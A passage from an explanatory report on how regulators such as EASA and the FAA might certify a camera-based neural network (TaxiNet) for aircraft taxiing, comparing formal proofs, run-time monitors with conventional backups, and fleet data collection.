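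Without a pilot, the monitors must handle these problems. The FAA calls small uncrewed aircraft "ideal vehicles" for gaining experience, because a crash would harm fewer people. It suggests that level D may be enough for such aircraft, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. The draft joint standard also includes uncrewed aircraft. But EASA classes taxiing without human intervention as Level 3, and guidance for that level is still a proposal.

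An unmanned version of the simulated aircraft, a Caravan, would gain little from the FAA's leniency because it weighs about four tonnes when loaded and would share the airport with passenger aircraft. The easiest first approval would probably be for a much smaller aircraft at a quiet airfield, or for a function that only advises a pilot.

### Has anyone approved such a system?

As of October 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have approved a camera-based neural network to steer or land a civil aircraft. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA had a framework for certifying a system that only assists a human, with certification expected in 2025. In a September 2026 paper, EASA still describes help for aircrew as something developers are exploring.

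Research has got somewhat further. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites work that fits machine learning into existing assurance processes up to level C, including a network that classifies runway signs. Showing that a development process is compatible with the rules is useful, but it doesn't mean a regulator has approved the system.

The FAA does mention one aviation system, the latest airborne collision avoidance standards (ACAS X), that uses risk models it describes as developed through machine learning. However, these models take only a few inputs, such as distance and speed, and produce a very large table with an advisory for each situation. An engineer can look up any entry in that table, but no such table exists for runway images.

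### Formal proof or architectural limits

Broadly, a developer who wants to put TaxiNet on an aircraft can either prove as much as possible about the network or build the aircraft so that the network can do little harm.

A supplement to DO-178C already lets developers of conventional software use formal methods, including proof, in place of some tests. EASA and Collins Aerospace have studied how the same methods could show that a trained model is stable. Proof is appealing because, in the tests of TinyTaxiNet, random disturbances seemed harmless but the worst ones steered the aircraft off the taxiway. A sample of tests can miss such cases, while a proof covers all those included in the model it uses.

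Katz and colleagues' closed-loop proof is difficult to use for certification because it depends on a second neural network, the image generator. A regulator would have to ask where the generator's training data came from, whether they represent the airport and how the generator performs on new scenes. The proof was supposed to answer these questions for TaxiNet, but it moves them to the generator. Local robustness proofs avoid the generator but guarantee too little about the aircraft.

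Christensen and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center, favour protecting the system through its architecture. They compress the tables for a simplified version of ACAS X into a neural network, then compare the network with the tables at every grid point. A small additional table, which the system consults first, stores the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. The best networks reproduce at least 97% of the data. The combined system is correct at every grid point even if the network is poor, though a worse network needs a bigger additional table.

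This solution is elegant, but it works only because the inputs can be listed and the right answer for each is already known. Neither is true of TaxiNet. Christensen and colleagues also overstate EASA's position when they write that it requires completely correct outputs. EASA asks for quantified limits on performance, and elsewhere they say that their method exceeds EASA's requirements.

For TaxiNet, an architectural limit has to apply to the aircraft's position or the steering command, as run-time assurance does. The main advantage of such a limit is that regulators know how to approve its parts. EASA lists monitoring with a conventional backup as one way to reduce the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain or verify a network. But EASA doesn't let the backup replace the safety assessment, and it may require the backup to be independent of the network.

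The FAA has its own doubts and asks why a backup that can guarantee safety should not be the primary system. For taxiing, a reasonable answer is that a monitor can be too inaccurate to steer by and still keep the aircraft on the runway. The FAA also asks how confident anyone can be in the backup. This is harder to answer for TaxiNet because the best monitor relies on GPS, and the camera is there partly for when GPS fails.

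One sentence in EASA's Concept Paper could limit this route further. Conventional practice sometimes allows a lower assurance level for parts with independent backups, but EASA currently rules out any such reduction for items inside the machine-learning part. Read strictly, this would mean that if wrong steering would be hazardous, a monitor could make the aircraft safer without making the network acceptable. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience grows.

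The two options work better together. A monitor's decision logic has few inputs, so engineers can prove it correct, as Cofer's team did. The same is true of the steering law and the perception contract. Then only the link between the real camera and the estimates depends on sampling, and experience in service could help most there. EASA already asks developers to record operational data, and the Daedalean system records the output of other sensors for comparison.

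An airline could run TaxiNet in the background while pilots steer, and compare each estimate with an accurate GPS position. At one image per second, a five-minute taxi would produce 300 labelled images. Showing an error rate below one in a million would take three million images, or 10,000 such taxis. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each taxiing four times a day, would complete these in 50 days. Successive images resemble each other, so the airline would actually need many times more images. But they would come from real cameras on real runways, and would include markings, shadows and puddles that no one had thought to simulate.
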